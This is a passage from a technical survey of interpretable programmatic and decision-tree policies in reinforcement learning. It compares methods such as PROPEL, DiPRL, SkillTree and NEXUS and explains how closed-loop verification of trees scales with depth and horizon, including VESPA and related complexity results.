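| Loops | The current line and the repetitions left | Climbing stairs of any length |
| General-purpose language | Lists of any length | Searching a maze |

A state machine has a finite set of modes. At each step, one rule δ(m, s) selects the next mode from the current mode m and state s, and another rule α(m, s) selects the action. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drives a car out of a parking space. The car goes forward and left until the car in front is too close, then backward and right, and alternates until the way is clear. The program doesn't fix the number of repetitions, so the same machine can in principle handle a tighter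 space.

Finding such a machine is difficult. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 of them, which on average solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the cases with less space. Two of the 30 solved every test case in both settings. Since the method can find a good machine, the others clearly failed because of the search. Neural policies solved 86% of the training cases but only 18% of the cases with less space, and none solved every case there.

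*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) points out that the complexity of state machines can also grow quadratically with the number of modes. Each mode may need a separate condition for switching to every other mode, so three modes need up to 6 conditions and twenty need up to 380. The study instead used a language with loops to control Karel, a simulated robot that walks around a grid and picks up markers. The study's method, LEAPS, represents programs as points in a continuous space and searches that space.

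Karel senses only its immediate surroundings, and on a staircase it can receive the same observation going up as going down. The LEAPS programs climbed the stairs both on the small training grids and on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the neural policies in the original comparison failed. Rajabpour and colleagues tried a simple network with the last action as an extra input. On the large grid, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks, while LEAPS did so on two. A recurrent network can store far more than the last action, but it averaged only 0.13 out of 1 on the stairs even on small grids, because its memory was harder to learn to use.

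This success should carry over to trees. Karel has four independent yes-or-no perceptions and five actions, so a policy that sees the perceptions and the last action has at most 16 × 6 = 96 different inputs. A tree with 96 leaves can reproduce any deterministic policy over these inputs.

Some tasks need a memory that grows. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with few walls, so that following a wall doesn't work, and used a language model to write and revise Python programs for it. The resulting program used breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of places to explore. It solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 even on the smaller ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because breadth-first search assumes the controller can jump between distant places, which a walking robot cannot do.

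### Racing programs on TORCS

Verma and colleagues tested their 2018 racing programs in the TORCS simulator, where the programs could read 29 sensors and had to set the steering and acceleration. One acceleration program used only two of the sensors. It adjusts the acceleration to bring the engine speed towards 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and towards 0.40 otherwise. The program has a short memory because the running sum in each PID controller covers only the last five readings.

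The table gives average lap times in seconds.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Program | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| Program without if-else | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program found without a teacher | 127.1 | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. Branching hardly mattered, and most of the performance came from the PID controllers, which engineers had supplied as building blocks.

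Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce this gap by keeping the teacher close to what a program can express. Their method, PROPEL, works in a cycle:

1. Start with a simple program, here a slow PID controller written by hand.
2. Add a small neural correction to the program's output and train the correction by reinforcement learning.
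3. Use the DAgger loop to fit a new program to the corrected controller.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

They ran each method 25 times on five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, or "crash" if more than half the runs never completed a lap.

| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.8 | 89.7 | 101.1 | crash | crash |
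| Program copied from the network | 108.3 | 126.8 | 163.3 | crash | crash |
| VIPER tree copied from the network | 83.6 | 87.5 | 110.6 | crash | crash |
| PROPEL program | 93.7 | 119.2 | 147.3 | 124.6 | 256.6 |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 | 79.4 | 109.8 | 118.8 | 236.0 |

The copies crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks they imitated, so the failures on the two hardest tracks came from the teacher networks. PROPEL is reliable partly because it starts from a handwritten controller, which took 313 seconds to lap G-Track but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a neural policy instead, it failed on several tracks.

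The trees were faster than the programs on every track, although they had no PID controllers to build on. But the programs transferred better to new tracks. There are 20 ways to train on one of the five tracks and drive on another. In 10 of them, at least half of the PROPEL programs completed a lap, while the same was true of the networks in only 2. The trees fell between the programs and the networks.

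Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred well simply because they drove slowly, so they retrained the neural policies with half the reward for speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap of the first training track, in 77 seconds on average, but 76% of those could also complete one new track and 69% the other. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, and all 4 transferred. This is good evidence that much of the programs' advantage came from cautious driving, which a change in the reward can also produce.

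The proofs about these programs are modest. Verma and colleagues proved in 2018 that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over the last six steps. A similar proof for a PROPEL program took 0.49 seconds. Neither proof includes a model of the car, so neither shows that the car stays on the track.

### DiPRL: training an if-else program directly

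*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Each program is a chain of the form "if B then A else …", where A is an action and B compares a weighted sum of the state variables with zero. Such a program is a narrow kind of oblique tree.

Ordinary programs are hard to train by gradient methods, because a small change in a program usually changes its behavior either not at all or abruptly. An earlier method, π-PRL, replaces the sharp tests with smooth ones and trains a weighted mixture of programs of different depths. At the end it keeps the most probable program and discards the rest, which may include parts that the policy needs. DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the mixture,

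H = −Σ p_d log p_d,

where p_d is the weight of the program of depth d. The entropy is zero when one program has all the weight. If the method keeps only the most probable program, the weight it discards is at most 1 − e^(−H), so a low entropy limits the damage.

Hu and colleagues tested this on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With six possible depths, the π-PRL mixture had an entropy of about 1.37, so extracting a single program could discard up to 75% of the mixture's weight. Extraction cut π-PRL's return from 0.63 to 0.32, and further training raised it only to 0.66. DiPRL's entropy was almost zero before extraction. The table gives the mean return over three training runs, with VIPER trees and programs limited to a depth of six.

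| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| Mountain Car | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |

DiPRL was clearly better than VIPER on the first two tasks and worse on the other two. The LunarLander result may be due more to oblique splits than to the training method, since Engelhardt and colleagues solved that task with just two levels of such splits.

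A program without memory nearly matched the network on DoorKey, although the task seems to resemble the corridor. The observation must therefore contain enough information to tell the stages apart. This means a lack of memory does not explain VIPER's low score, and its axis-aligned splits or its search are more likely causes.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL's language has only if-else statements. If the best strategy for a long task needs loops or operators that refer to time, DiPRL may settle on a program that is readable but performs worse. They plan to add such constructs, and they leave for future work whether people find the programs easier to understand.

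### Trees that choose among skills

Another way to shorten a long task is to divide the controller into two layers. The top layer selects a *skill*, a short piece of behavior such as reaching for a kettle, and the bottom layer turns the skill into motor commands. The top layer then makes far fewer decisions, and it picks from a short list instead of outputting a set of continuous forces.

Wen, Li and colleagues, in *SkillTree*, applied this to simulated robot arms that have to complete several subtasks in order, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle, turning on a burner and switching on a light. In the kitchen tasks, the controller receives 60 numbers and outputs 9, and an episode lasts 280 steps. The method has four stages:

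1. A neural network learns 16 skills from ten-step pieces of recorded demonstrations (8 skills in the CALVIN task).
2. A *soft tree*, which uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no tests, learns by reinforcement learning to choose a skill every ten steps.
3. CART copies the choices of the soft tree into an ordinary tree with at most six levels.
4. In operation, the ordinary tree selects a skill, and a neural decoder computes the motor commands for the next ten steps from the skill and the current state.

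The tree therefore makes only 28 decisions per kitchen episode. The table gives the average number of completed subtasks. Its middle column gives the result for the better of two CART trees that directly imitated a neural policy's motor commands.

| Task | Neural policy with skills | CART on motor commands (about 1,000 leaves) | SkillTree (64 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set of subtasks | 3.08 | 2.11 | 3.25 |
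| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 1.20 | 2.62 |
| CALVIN | 2.80 | 1.49 | 3.00 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

On the first kitchen task, even a tree with three levels and seven tests completed an average of 3.03 subtasks. Once the skills exist, choosing among them is therefore very simple. These trees have no memory and probably don't need any, because the positions of the kettle and the other objects show which subtasks are complete.

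The comparison with CART exaggerates how much SkillTree's tree contributes. Its count of 64 leaves excludes the neural decoder, which does all the detailed control. The CART trees learned from 1,000 recorded episodes, apparently without the DAgger loop, so some of their errors may come from drifting into unfamiliar states. Their teacher also commits to each skill for several steps, so its motor command depends on an earlier choice that a memoryless tree cannot observe.

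SkillTree's skills are identified only by number, so Wen and colleagues worked out what each one does by forcing the controller to use only that skill and recording which subtasks it completed. They acknowledge that the tree does not suit image input and that the method needs demonstrations from which to learn the skills.

### Seaquest with four rules

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, designed skills that do have names. Their system, NEXUS, plays the submarine game Seaquest. At every step, the following rules choose one of three skills:

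```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board: surface
else if an enemy is close: fight
else if a diver is available: rescue
else: fight
```

Each skill is a separate neural network with its own reward. GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual. Emunds and colleagues then corrected details such as thresholds and the order of the rules. The top layer was therefore written directly rather than distilled from a neural teacher.

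They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, a 2023 method whose rules select the game's basic actions. For example, one rule selects firing left if the submarine is facing left and a visible enemy is on that side at the same depth. NUDGE needs 16 rules with 46 conditions for Seaquest, while the NEXUS rules above contain four conditions. A second version of NEXUS has two rules with three conditions, but these only narrow down the list of skills, and a neural network makes the final choice. The averages below come from the six-run study by Emunds and colleagues, who also ran NUDGE themselves.

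| Controller | Rules for Seaquest | Seaquest return | Divers rescued | Kangaroo return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 |
| NEXUS, rules and a network choose | 2 | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 |
| NEXUS, a network chooses | none | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 |
| One network without skills | none | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 |

Using fewer rules does not guarantee a better or worse policy. In Seaquest, replacing the neural top layer with four rules did not lower the score. The large difference from NUDGE probably comes from the neural skills, since every controller with neural skills scored above 2,000. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs platforms to rescue a young kangaroo, NUDGE scored higher than both rule-based versions of NEXUS, but returns varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain.

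The rules also helped when Emunds and colleagues removed all enemies from Seaquest without retraining. The four-rule version scored 9,417, while the network without skills and the version with a neural top layer both scored zero. The controllers received the positions of all objects directly from the game. When the researchers added missed detections and noise absent from training, every method lost much of its Seaquest return.

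### Contracts for neural skills

These top layers are short, but the skills they select remain neural, so a person can read why NEXUS surfaces but not how. Likewise, a proof about the rules can establish that the controller always selects "surface" when oxygen is low, but not that the submarine reaches the surface.

Suppose the rule selects "surface" when 20 units of oxygen remain, and the submarine uses one unit per step. The surfacing skill takes up to 15 steps in open water, but 25 when the submarine has to avoid a shark. The submarine can then run out of oxygen even though the top layer made the right choice at every step.

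To close the gap, each skill k needs a *contract*. It consists of a set of starting states P_k, a set of final states Q_k and a time limit t_k. The contract holds if, from every state in P_k, the skill keeps the system safe and brings it into Q_k within t_k steps. The proof about the top layer then has two parts:

1. Every starting state of the task lies in P_k for the skill that the top layer selects there.
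2. Every state in which a skill can end lies in the starting set of the skill that the top layer selects next.

For a tree with a few leaves, this may be a short calculation. Proving the contracts is harder, because a verifier has to analyse each neural network together with the physics. The hierarchy makes this easier because a SkillTree skill runs for 10 steps instead of 280, but the proof would still need a model of how a robot arm touches and moves objects.

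The contract must also match how the top layer switches between skills. NEXUS selects a skill again at every step, so it can interrupt a rescue halfway through when an enemy approaches. A contract that specifies the result only for a skill that runs to the end does not cover this case. Surfacing for oxygen is less likely to be interrupted, because it has the highest priority and the oxygen stays low until the submarine reaches the surface.

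Statistical tests are a weaker substitute for a proof, because small risks add up over an episode, as they do with an object detector. If each of the 28 skill choices in a kitchen episode independently has a 99% chance of ending as intended, all of them do so only about 75% of the time.

Emunds and colleagues describe a related method from 2026, SCALAR, in which a language model writes down the preconditions and effects of each skill. These have the form of a contract, but they are not proven, because the method refines them from recorded episodes. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) avoids neural skills by using a state machine in which every mode is a readable program, so a verifier can in principle analyse the whole policy. This suits tasks with simple basic actions, such as Karel's moves and turns. For a robot arm, the programs in the bottom layer would run into all the difficulties of smooth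 control again.

An engineer can also use skills that come with a proof. The cart-pole tree with linear leaves that Bastani and colleagues proved stable is a small example. A readable top layer could safely switch to this tree inside the small region that the proof covers, but another skill would first have to bring the cart and pole there, and that skill would need a contract too.

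## Verifying one tree in closed loop: how the cost grows with depth and horizon

The stability proof for the cart-pole tree with linear leaves took only 3.9 seconds, partly because one formula controls the system throughout the region it covers. Most trees keep switching between leaves, and a verifier has to account for every switch. The computation needed to check a single decision is roughly proportional to the tree's number of leaves. Over many steps in closed loop, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the tree has only two or three tests.

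### Checking a single decision

One property of a single decision is its *robustness*, the smallest change in the measurements that would change the action. A good example is a cart-pole tree from *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023):

```
if pole angle <= -0.014 then push left
else if angular velocity <= -0.201 then push left
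else push right
```

Suppose the angle is 0.01 and the angular velocity is 0, so the tree pushes right. The action changes only if the measured state moves into one of the two leaves that push left. The nearer one is 0.024 away in angle, and the other is 0.201 away in angular velocity. As long as each measurement is wrong by less than 0.024, the tree still pushes right. This calculation takes one check per leaf, but it does not show whether pushing right keeps the pole up.

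Bastani and colleagues ran this check on their Atari Pong trees by solving a small optimisation problem for each leaf with a different action. The 769-node tree, which has 385 leaves, took just under 2.9 seconds per state. The 7,967-node tree from plain DAgger has about ten times as many leaves and took 12 to 14 times as long, at 36 to 40 seconds. They also trained a neural policy on the same inputs and checked it at the same five states with the verifier Reluplex. Four of these checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Marzari and colleagues describe today's tools for single-step checks on networks as mature, so the difference in time between trees and networks is probably smaller now.

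### Unrolling the steps into one formula

*Bounded model checking* turns a question about many steps into one large formula. For a tree and a horizon of n steps, it works as follows:

1. Create a separate copy of the state variables for each step, from s₀ to s_n.
2. For each step, write one case per leaf: if s_t lies in the leaf's box, then s_{t+1} is the state that the physics produces from s_t and the leaf's action.
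3. Require s₀ to be an allowed starting state and at least one state to be unsafe.
4. Give the formula to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy all of it.

Any values the solver finds describe a failing episode. If it proves that none exist, the tree is safe for n steps.

The formula stays fairly small. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves and the proof covers up to 40 steps, which makes 640 cases, not counting those that describe the ball's bounces. The number of leaf sequences is far larger, at 16⁴⁰ or about 10⁴⁸, yet Z3, the solver Bastani and colleagues used, finished in under 5 seconds. Solvers of this kind find choices that contradict each other and skip every sequence that contains them. Most leaf sequences are impossible for a ball that moves in straight lines, so the solver can skip nearly all of them.

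Bastani and colleagues proved that the repaired tree never loses, however long the game lasts, by verifying only 40 steps of play. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and come back. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half always returns to the upper half within that time. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers the whole game.

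The solver had found an episode in which the original tree failed. The neural teacher did not lose in that episode, so distillation had introduced the error. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the error, without any change to the tree.

The cart-pole proof has no such repeating argument, so it covers only the ten steps in the formula. The tree has two leaves, which allows at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaf sequences, and Z3 finished the proof in 1.5 seconds.

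Unrolling has two drawbacks. Solvers such as Z3 work best with linear formulas, which is why the cart-pole proof used a linear approximation of the physics. The formula also describes the system only at the moments when the tree chooses an action. Schilling and colleagues point out that a drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two such moments without the check detecting it.

### Pushing a set of states through the tree

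The other method follows the reachable set instead of searching for a single failing episode. Schilling and colleagues and König and colleagues both use it. In its simplest form, one step works like this:

1. Take a box that contains the current states and start at the top of the tree.
2. If the whole box lies on one side of the threshold, follow only that branch. If the box straddles the threshold, cut it there and send one piece down each branch.
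3. At each leaf, apply the leaf's action and compute a box that contains all the next states.
4. Check whether any of the new boxes extends outside the safe region.
5. Drop every box that lies inside another one, and repeat with the rest.

Step 5 loses nothing, because the larger box already covers every state in the smaller one.

The two-leaf balancing tree for x' = 1.2x + u, which applies −0.1 above zero and +0.1 otherwise, shows how this can produce a proof. Suppose x starts anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. This interval contains the threshold at zero, so the verifier splits it into [−0.1, 0] and [0, 0.1]. After one step, the left piece becomes [−0.02, 0.1] and the right piece becomes [−0.1, 0.02]. Both lie inside the starting interval, so the verifier has found a *fixpoint*, meaning that further steps cannot reach any new states. This proves that x stays between −0.1 and 0.1 forever.

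With several variables, the boxes are usually larger than the true sets. Suppose a swinging motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. The verifier then turns this box and encloses it again, so the area doubles at every step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 256 times as large. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*.

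A *zonotope*, a symmetric shape with parallel opposite sides, can turn and stretch without such error. But if a threshold cuts a zonotope, the pieces are usually not zonotopes, so the verifier must enclose them in larger ones. An axis-aligned cut splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. König and colleagues therefore chose boxes for cart-pole, where trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for Mountain Car, where position and speed affect each other strongly.

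Schilling and colleagues describe the sets with *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. Taylor models can follow curved sets closely and cover the time between control steps. After a cut, however, the method replaces each piece with a box, which is its main source of error.

### How cuts multiply

A tree with L leaves can cut each set into at most L pieces at each step, so one initial set can become at most Lⁿ sets after n steps. A full tree with D levels of tests has 2^D leaves, which makes the limit 2^(Dn). For a tree with four levels and a horizon of ten steps, this is about 10¹² sets. Adding a fifth level would multiply the limit by 1,024, and adding an eleventh step instead would multiply it by 16.

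Real runs usually stay far below this limit, because most sets lie entirely on one side of most thresholds. If the tree splits each set in two only once every m steps, there are 2^(n/m) sets after n steps, regardless of how many leaves the tree has.

| Steps between cuts | Sets after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,024 |
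| 50 | 16 |

A verifier can also avoid a cut if the leaves on both sides give the same action. In the cart-pole tree above, a box that straddles the angle threshold can stay whole if all its angular velocities are below −0.201, because both branches then lead to a left push.

Dropping sets that are contained in others can save even more work than avoiding cuts. In the balancing example, each step stretches every piece by 20%, so after 200 steps the combined width of the pieces is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times the original width. All the pieces still lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a verifier that never dropped any would have to store at least 7 × 10¹⁵ overlapping pieces, while one that drops contained sets stores only two. The same stretching makes cuts unavoidable in an unstable system with fixed actions, because even a very small set grows until it straddles a threshold or leaves the safe region.

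Dividing the starting set into smaller sets delays the first cuts and makes the enclosures tighter, but it multiplies the number of runs. Splitting each variable's range in half gives 16 starting boxes with four variables and 64 with six.

### What the complexity results rule out

Schilling and colleagues proved that a better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in general. They studied the *reach-avoid problem*, which is to decide whether the system reaches a goal region from every starting state without first entering an unsafe region. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and no such problem has a known polynomial-time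 algorithm.

The result holds even when the physics just adds the action to the state. The proof uses a tree to simulate a computer with a limited tape. Each tape cell has a state variable that stores its symbol, and two more variables store the computer's internal state and the position of its reading head. The tree's tests look up the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the leaf's action then updates the variables as the computer would. Each control step carries out one step of the computation, so predicting whether the system reaches the goal means predicting whether the computer accepts its input. A computer with three internal states, three cells and four symbols needs a tree with 36 leaves.

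This proof relies on very long horizons. The small machine just described may need 576 steps, and the same kind of machine with 22 cells may need about 10¹⁵. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a check over 200 steps is hard. The evidence for that comes from running verifiers on actual trees.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every tree. A tree can simulate a program that adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from either of two counters and jumps to another line if a counter is zero. This takes only three state variables, one for each counter and one for the current line. Such programs can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that solved the verification problem would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

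Undecidability rules out a method that works for every tree, but proofs for particular trees are still possible. For example, the toy Pong argument and the fixpoint in the balancing example both hold over unlimited time.

### The trees that Schilling and colleagues verified

Schilling and colleagues tested their method on a laptop with five trees copied from neural networks. Their paper gives two different times for each tree, one in a table and one in the text.

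| System | Nodes | Levels of tests | Time in the table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 10 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 2 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 3 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 3 | 7 s | 16 s |

The times in the table are averages of ten runs. The paper doesn't explain what the times in the text include. According to the code's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the scripts run each verification twice because the first run also compiles the program. The longer times may include compilation, although it is then unclear why the Acrobot times hardly differ. The averages are safer to use, and Schilling (2023) repeats them in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*.

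The quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, has to follow a planned path without leaving a corridor. Its state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The tree chooses one of eight actions in each of 30 control periods. Because the tree has 89 leaves, the worst case would be 89³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸, sets. The analysis finished in minutes, so the tree must have cut the sets very rarely.

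The Acrobot tree, with seven nodes, took longer to verify than the quadrotor tree, with 177. Schilling and colleagues conclude from their experience that size is not necessarily a good measure of difficulty, and that what matters most is how many times the reachable set partly crosses a decision boundary. The comparison supports this only loosely, because the two systems also have different physics. A stricter test would compare trees of different sizes on the same system and count the crossings for each.

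The cart-pole proof covers only the pole. It shows that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians over 25 control steps, and a fixpoint then extends the result to unlimited time. The tree never tests the cart's position or speed, and in this model neither affects how the pole moves, so the problem has only two variables. The standard task also limits how far the cart may move, but this tree does not respond as the cart approaches that limit. König and colleagues could not prove any cart-pole tree safe for 200 steps, but their safety condition includes the cart's position, so the two results are compatible.

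The other proofs also have narrow conditions. The Mountain Car proof shows that the tree reaches the top within 132 steps, but it covers only 30% of the standard starting positions. The Acrobot proofs cover a single starting point and a patch 0.001 radians wide in each angle, with no initial motion.

A preliminary attempt to verify cart-pole swing-up, where the pole starts out hanging down, failed. Engelhardt and colleagues had found that axis-aligned trees need more than ten levels for this task. The pole also passes through a wide range of angles and speeds on its way up, so the sets have many chances to cross a threshold.

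The tree-specific method made a large difference. Schilling and colleagues also gave the same problems to JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. On cart-pole, it completed four control periods in 22 seconds and then got stuck at the first cut. A general tool has to consider every possible switch, while the tree method follows only the branches that the current set can reach.

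### Are trees easier to verify than networks?

The quadrotor tree imitates a neural controller from *Verisig* (2018), so their verification times can be compared directly. *Verisig* split the starting set into 16 parts to verify the network, which took 11 to 59 minutes per part and about 7.5 hours in total. The tree method verified the whole starting set at once in 84 seconds, more than 300 times faster. If it instead took the 6.5 minutes given in the text, it was still about 70 times faster.

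Much of this advantage came from using an older tool to verify the network. The verifier introduced in *POLAR-Express* (2023) took 13.1 seconds on one of the 16 parts, where Verisig had taken 1,837. If the other parts took about as long, the whole network would need roughly three and a half minutes, about 2.5 times the table's figure for the tree. The experiments ran on different computers, so even this ratio is uncertain.

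A tree can also be harder to verify than a network. Most neural controllers give similar actions in similar states, so a set of nearby states tends to stay together. A tree can give opposite actions to two states on either side of a threshold and drive them apart. Schilling describes the two problems as orthogonal because networks have infinitely many continuous actions, while trees have finitely many discontinuous ones. The quadrotor network is an exception because it also chooses from a finite list of actions, so comparing a tree with it may favor the tree more than a comparison with a smooth controller would.

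On Mountain Car, *Verisig* proved that a neural network with two layers of 16 neurons reaches the goal with a reward of at least 90 from 95% of the standard starting positions. The proof took about three hours in total. Among the remaining 5%, it found a starting position from which the network actually fails, with a reward of only 88.

### VESPA: using failed proofs to repair trees

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, uses failed proofs to retrain a tree:

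1. Push the starting set through the closed loop until a set leaves the safe region.
2. Trace the part outside the region back along its recorded actions, for ten steps on cart-pole, to find states from which the failure began.
3. Train the tree further by reinforcement learning, starting half of the episodes in those states and half in normal starting states.
4. Verify the new tree, and on cart-pole keep it if the verifier proves at least as many safe steps as before.
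5. Repeat up to 11 times on cart-pole, or up to 5 times on Mountain Car.

The trees had up to seven levels and were trained by reinforcement learning, without a neural teacher. But the verifier works on any axis-aligned tree, including distilled ones.

High return was a poor sign of safety for both the directly trained trees and the VIPER trees. König and colleagues selected three trees of each kind, all with an average return of at least 490. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. The VIPER tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts would pass a test of 1,000 episodes 99.99% of the time. An engineer would need to run about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

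One failure in eight million episodes may be acceptable if the starting states really are random. But the failing states may lie close together, and a machine with a slightly tilted sensor or a worn part could start among them every time.

The table compares VESPA with a version of the same loop in which all training episodes begin in normal starting states. On Mountain Car, König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and verified each separately.

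| | Cart-pole | Continuous Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Property to prove | Cart and pole stay within their limits for 200 steps | Car reaches the goal within 200 steps |
| Runs per method | 48 | 60 |
| Before retraining | 63.8 safe steps on average | 55.7% of intervals proved |
| After VESPA | at least 92.7 safe steps | 99.6% of intervals proved |
| After normal retraining | at least 85.2 safe steps | 99.2% of intervals proved |
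| Complete proofs with VESPA | 0 | 53 |
| Complete proofs with normal retraining | 0 | 46 |
| Average return before and after VESPA | 496, then 423 | 84, then 92 |

VESPA's main advantage on cart-pole was speed. After two rounds, its trees averaged at least 85.1 proved steps, which normal retraining needed ten rounds to match. On Mountain Car, normal retraining alone produced complete proofs in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the improvement there did not depend on the failed proofs.

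The Mountain Car result is strong because the 53 proofs cover every standard starting position. The advance over earlier work is smaller than it appears from König and colleagues' comparison. They describe related proofs as covering only 15% to 30% of these positions, but the network proof in *Verisig* covered 95%.

The cart-pole figures need more caution. In 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 others, the verifier ran out of memory, so the true number of safe steps may be higher than reported. König and colleagues also left out 13 trees because the verifier ran out of memory before finding any violation. The average of 63.8 therefore describes only trees whose proofs failed early. The return also fell, probably because the retraining episodes ended after 200 steps while the return counts up to 500.

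*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), a study from the same month, also follows boxes through the closed loop, for controllers defined on a finite partition of the inputs. When a box becomes unsafe, its method, ReachECO, uses the failed proof more directly. It derives constraints that the repaired controller must satisfy, instead of adding training episodes.

### Why cart-pole exhausts the memory

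The verifier completed proofs over 200 steps on Mountain Car but not on cart-pole, although König and colleagues used a powerful GPU for both. Several differences between the tasks probably contribute to this result.

Mountain Car has two state variables, and the car always starts at rest, so the starting set is a line that the verifier can divide very finely. Dividing all four cart-pole variables into 16,384 parts each would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes. The verifier can also drop a set of Mountain Car states once it reaches the goal, but it must keep every cart-pole set in memory until the last step or until another set contains it. Containment is harder with four variables because the larger box must cover the smaller one in all of them. Cart-pole trees also switch actions often, and each switch can lead to a cut.

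Loose boxes add to the problem. On cart-pole, König and colleagues measured a median excess width of at most 0.02% per step, but a box that extends even slightly past a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action, and that piece then follows its own path. In 21 cases, they divided the part of the starting set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one again. In 16 of these cases, all the smaller boxes remained safe beyond the step where the original proof had failed.

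In a Mountain Car test with a coarser division of the starting positions, nearly all the failed proofs reflected real faults in the tree rather than an overly conservative verifier. Of the intervals without a proof, 98.6% contained an actual episode that missed the goal.

Adding memory extends the horizon only slightly if the number of boxes grows exponentially. Suppose a verifier has room for a billion boxes and fills up at step 93, and the number of boxes has grown by the same factor at every step. That factor is about 1.25, so doubling the memory would add only about three steps, and reaching step 200 would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ boxes. Growth may slow if more boxes overlap later, but the calculation shows why the verifier needs to store fewer sets.

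Memory use also depends on the order in which the verifier explores branches. If it follows one branch to the end before starting the next, it stores only the sets still waiting along that branch, which takes much less memory. But it can no longer compare all the sets from one step and drop the redundant ones, so it may take far longer.

Before starting a proof, an engineer can estimate its difficulty by simulating groups of episodes from almost identical starting states and recording how soon the tree gives different actions within a group. If this happens about every 20 steps, a proof over 200 steps may need only around a thousand sets. If it happens every other step, the proof depends on whether the verifier can drop nearly all of the sets. Removing tests that do not affect the return may help if their thresholds lie in regions that the reachable sets enter.

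Avoiding the long horizon is often the best approach, as in toy Pong. If an engineer can find a region from which the system always returns to it safely within 20 steps, a 20-step proof covers unlimited time. The standard starting box for cart-pole is too small. It allows cart speeds between −0.05 and 0.05, but a single push changes the speed by about 0.2, which can take it outside that range. The region must be larger and must also limit the cart's position. The tree can keep the cart within that limit only if it tests the position or some quantity that depends on it.

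## Verifying ensembles, programs and teams of controllers

With a single tree, a verifier has to check at most one case per leaf at each control step. Other students combine several choices in one step. A program may run many `if` statements in a row, an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, and a team has a controller for every robot. The number of combinations can be far larger than the number of parts, so a student that looks small can take a lot of computation to verify.

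### Paths through a program

Here is a short program for cart-pole that builds up a force in separate steps:

```
force = 0
if angle > 0 then force = force + 2
if angular velocity > 0 then force = force + 1
if position > 1 then force = force - 1
```

Each `if` can go either way regardless of the others, so the program has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A sequence of b such statements has up to 2^b paths per control step and up to 2^(bn) over n steps. Ten statements give 1,024 paths in one step and about 10³⁰ in ten steps. A decision tree with the same behavior may need 1,024 leaves. The program is much quicker to read than that tree, but a verifier that follows every path still has to check all 1,024 paths at each step.

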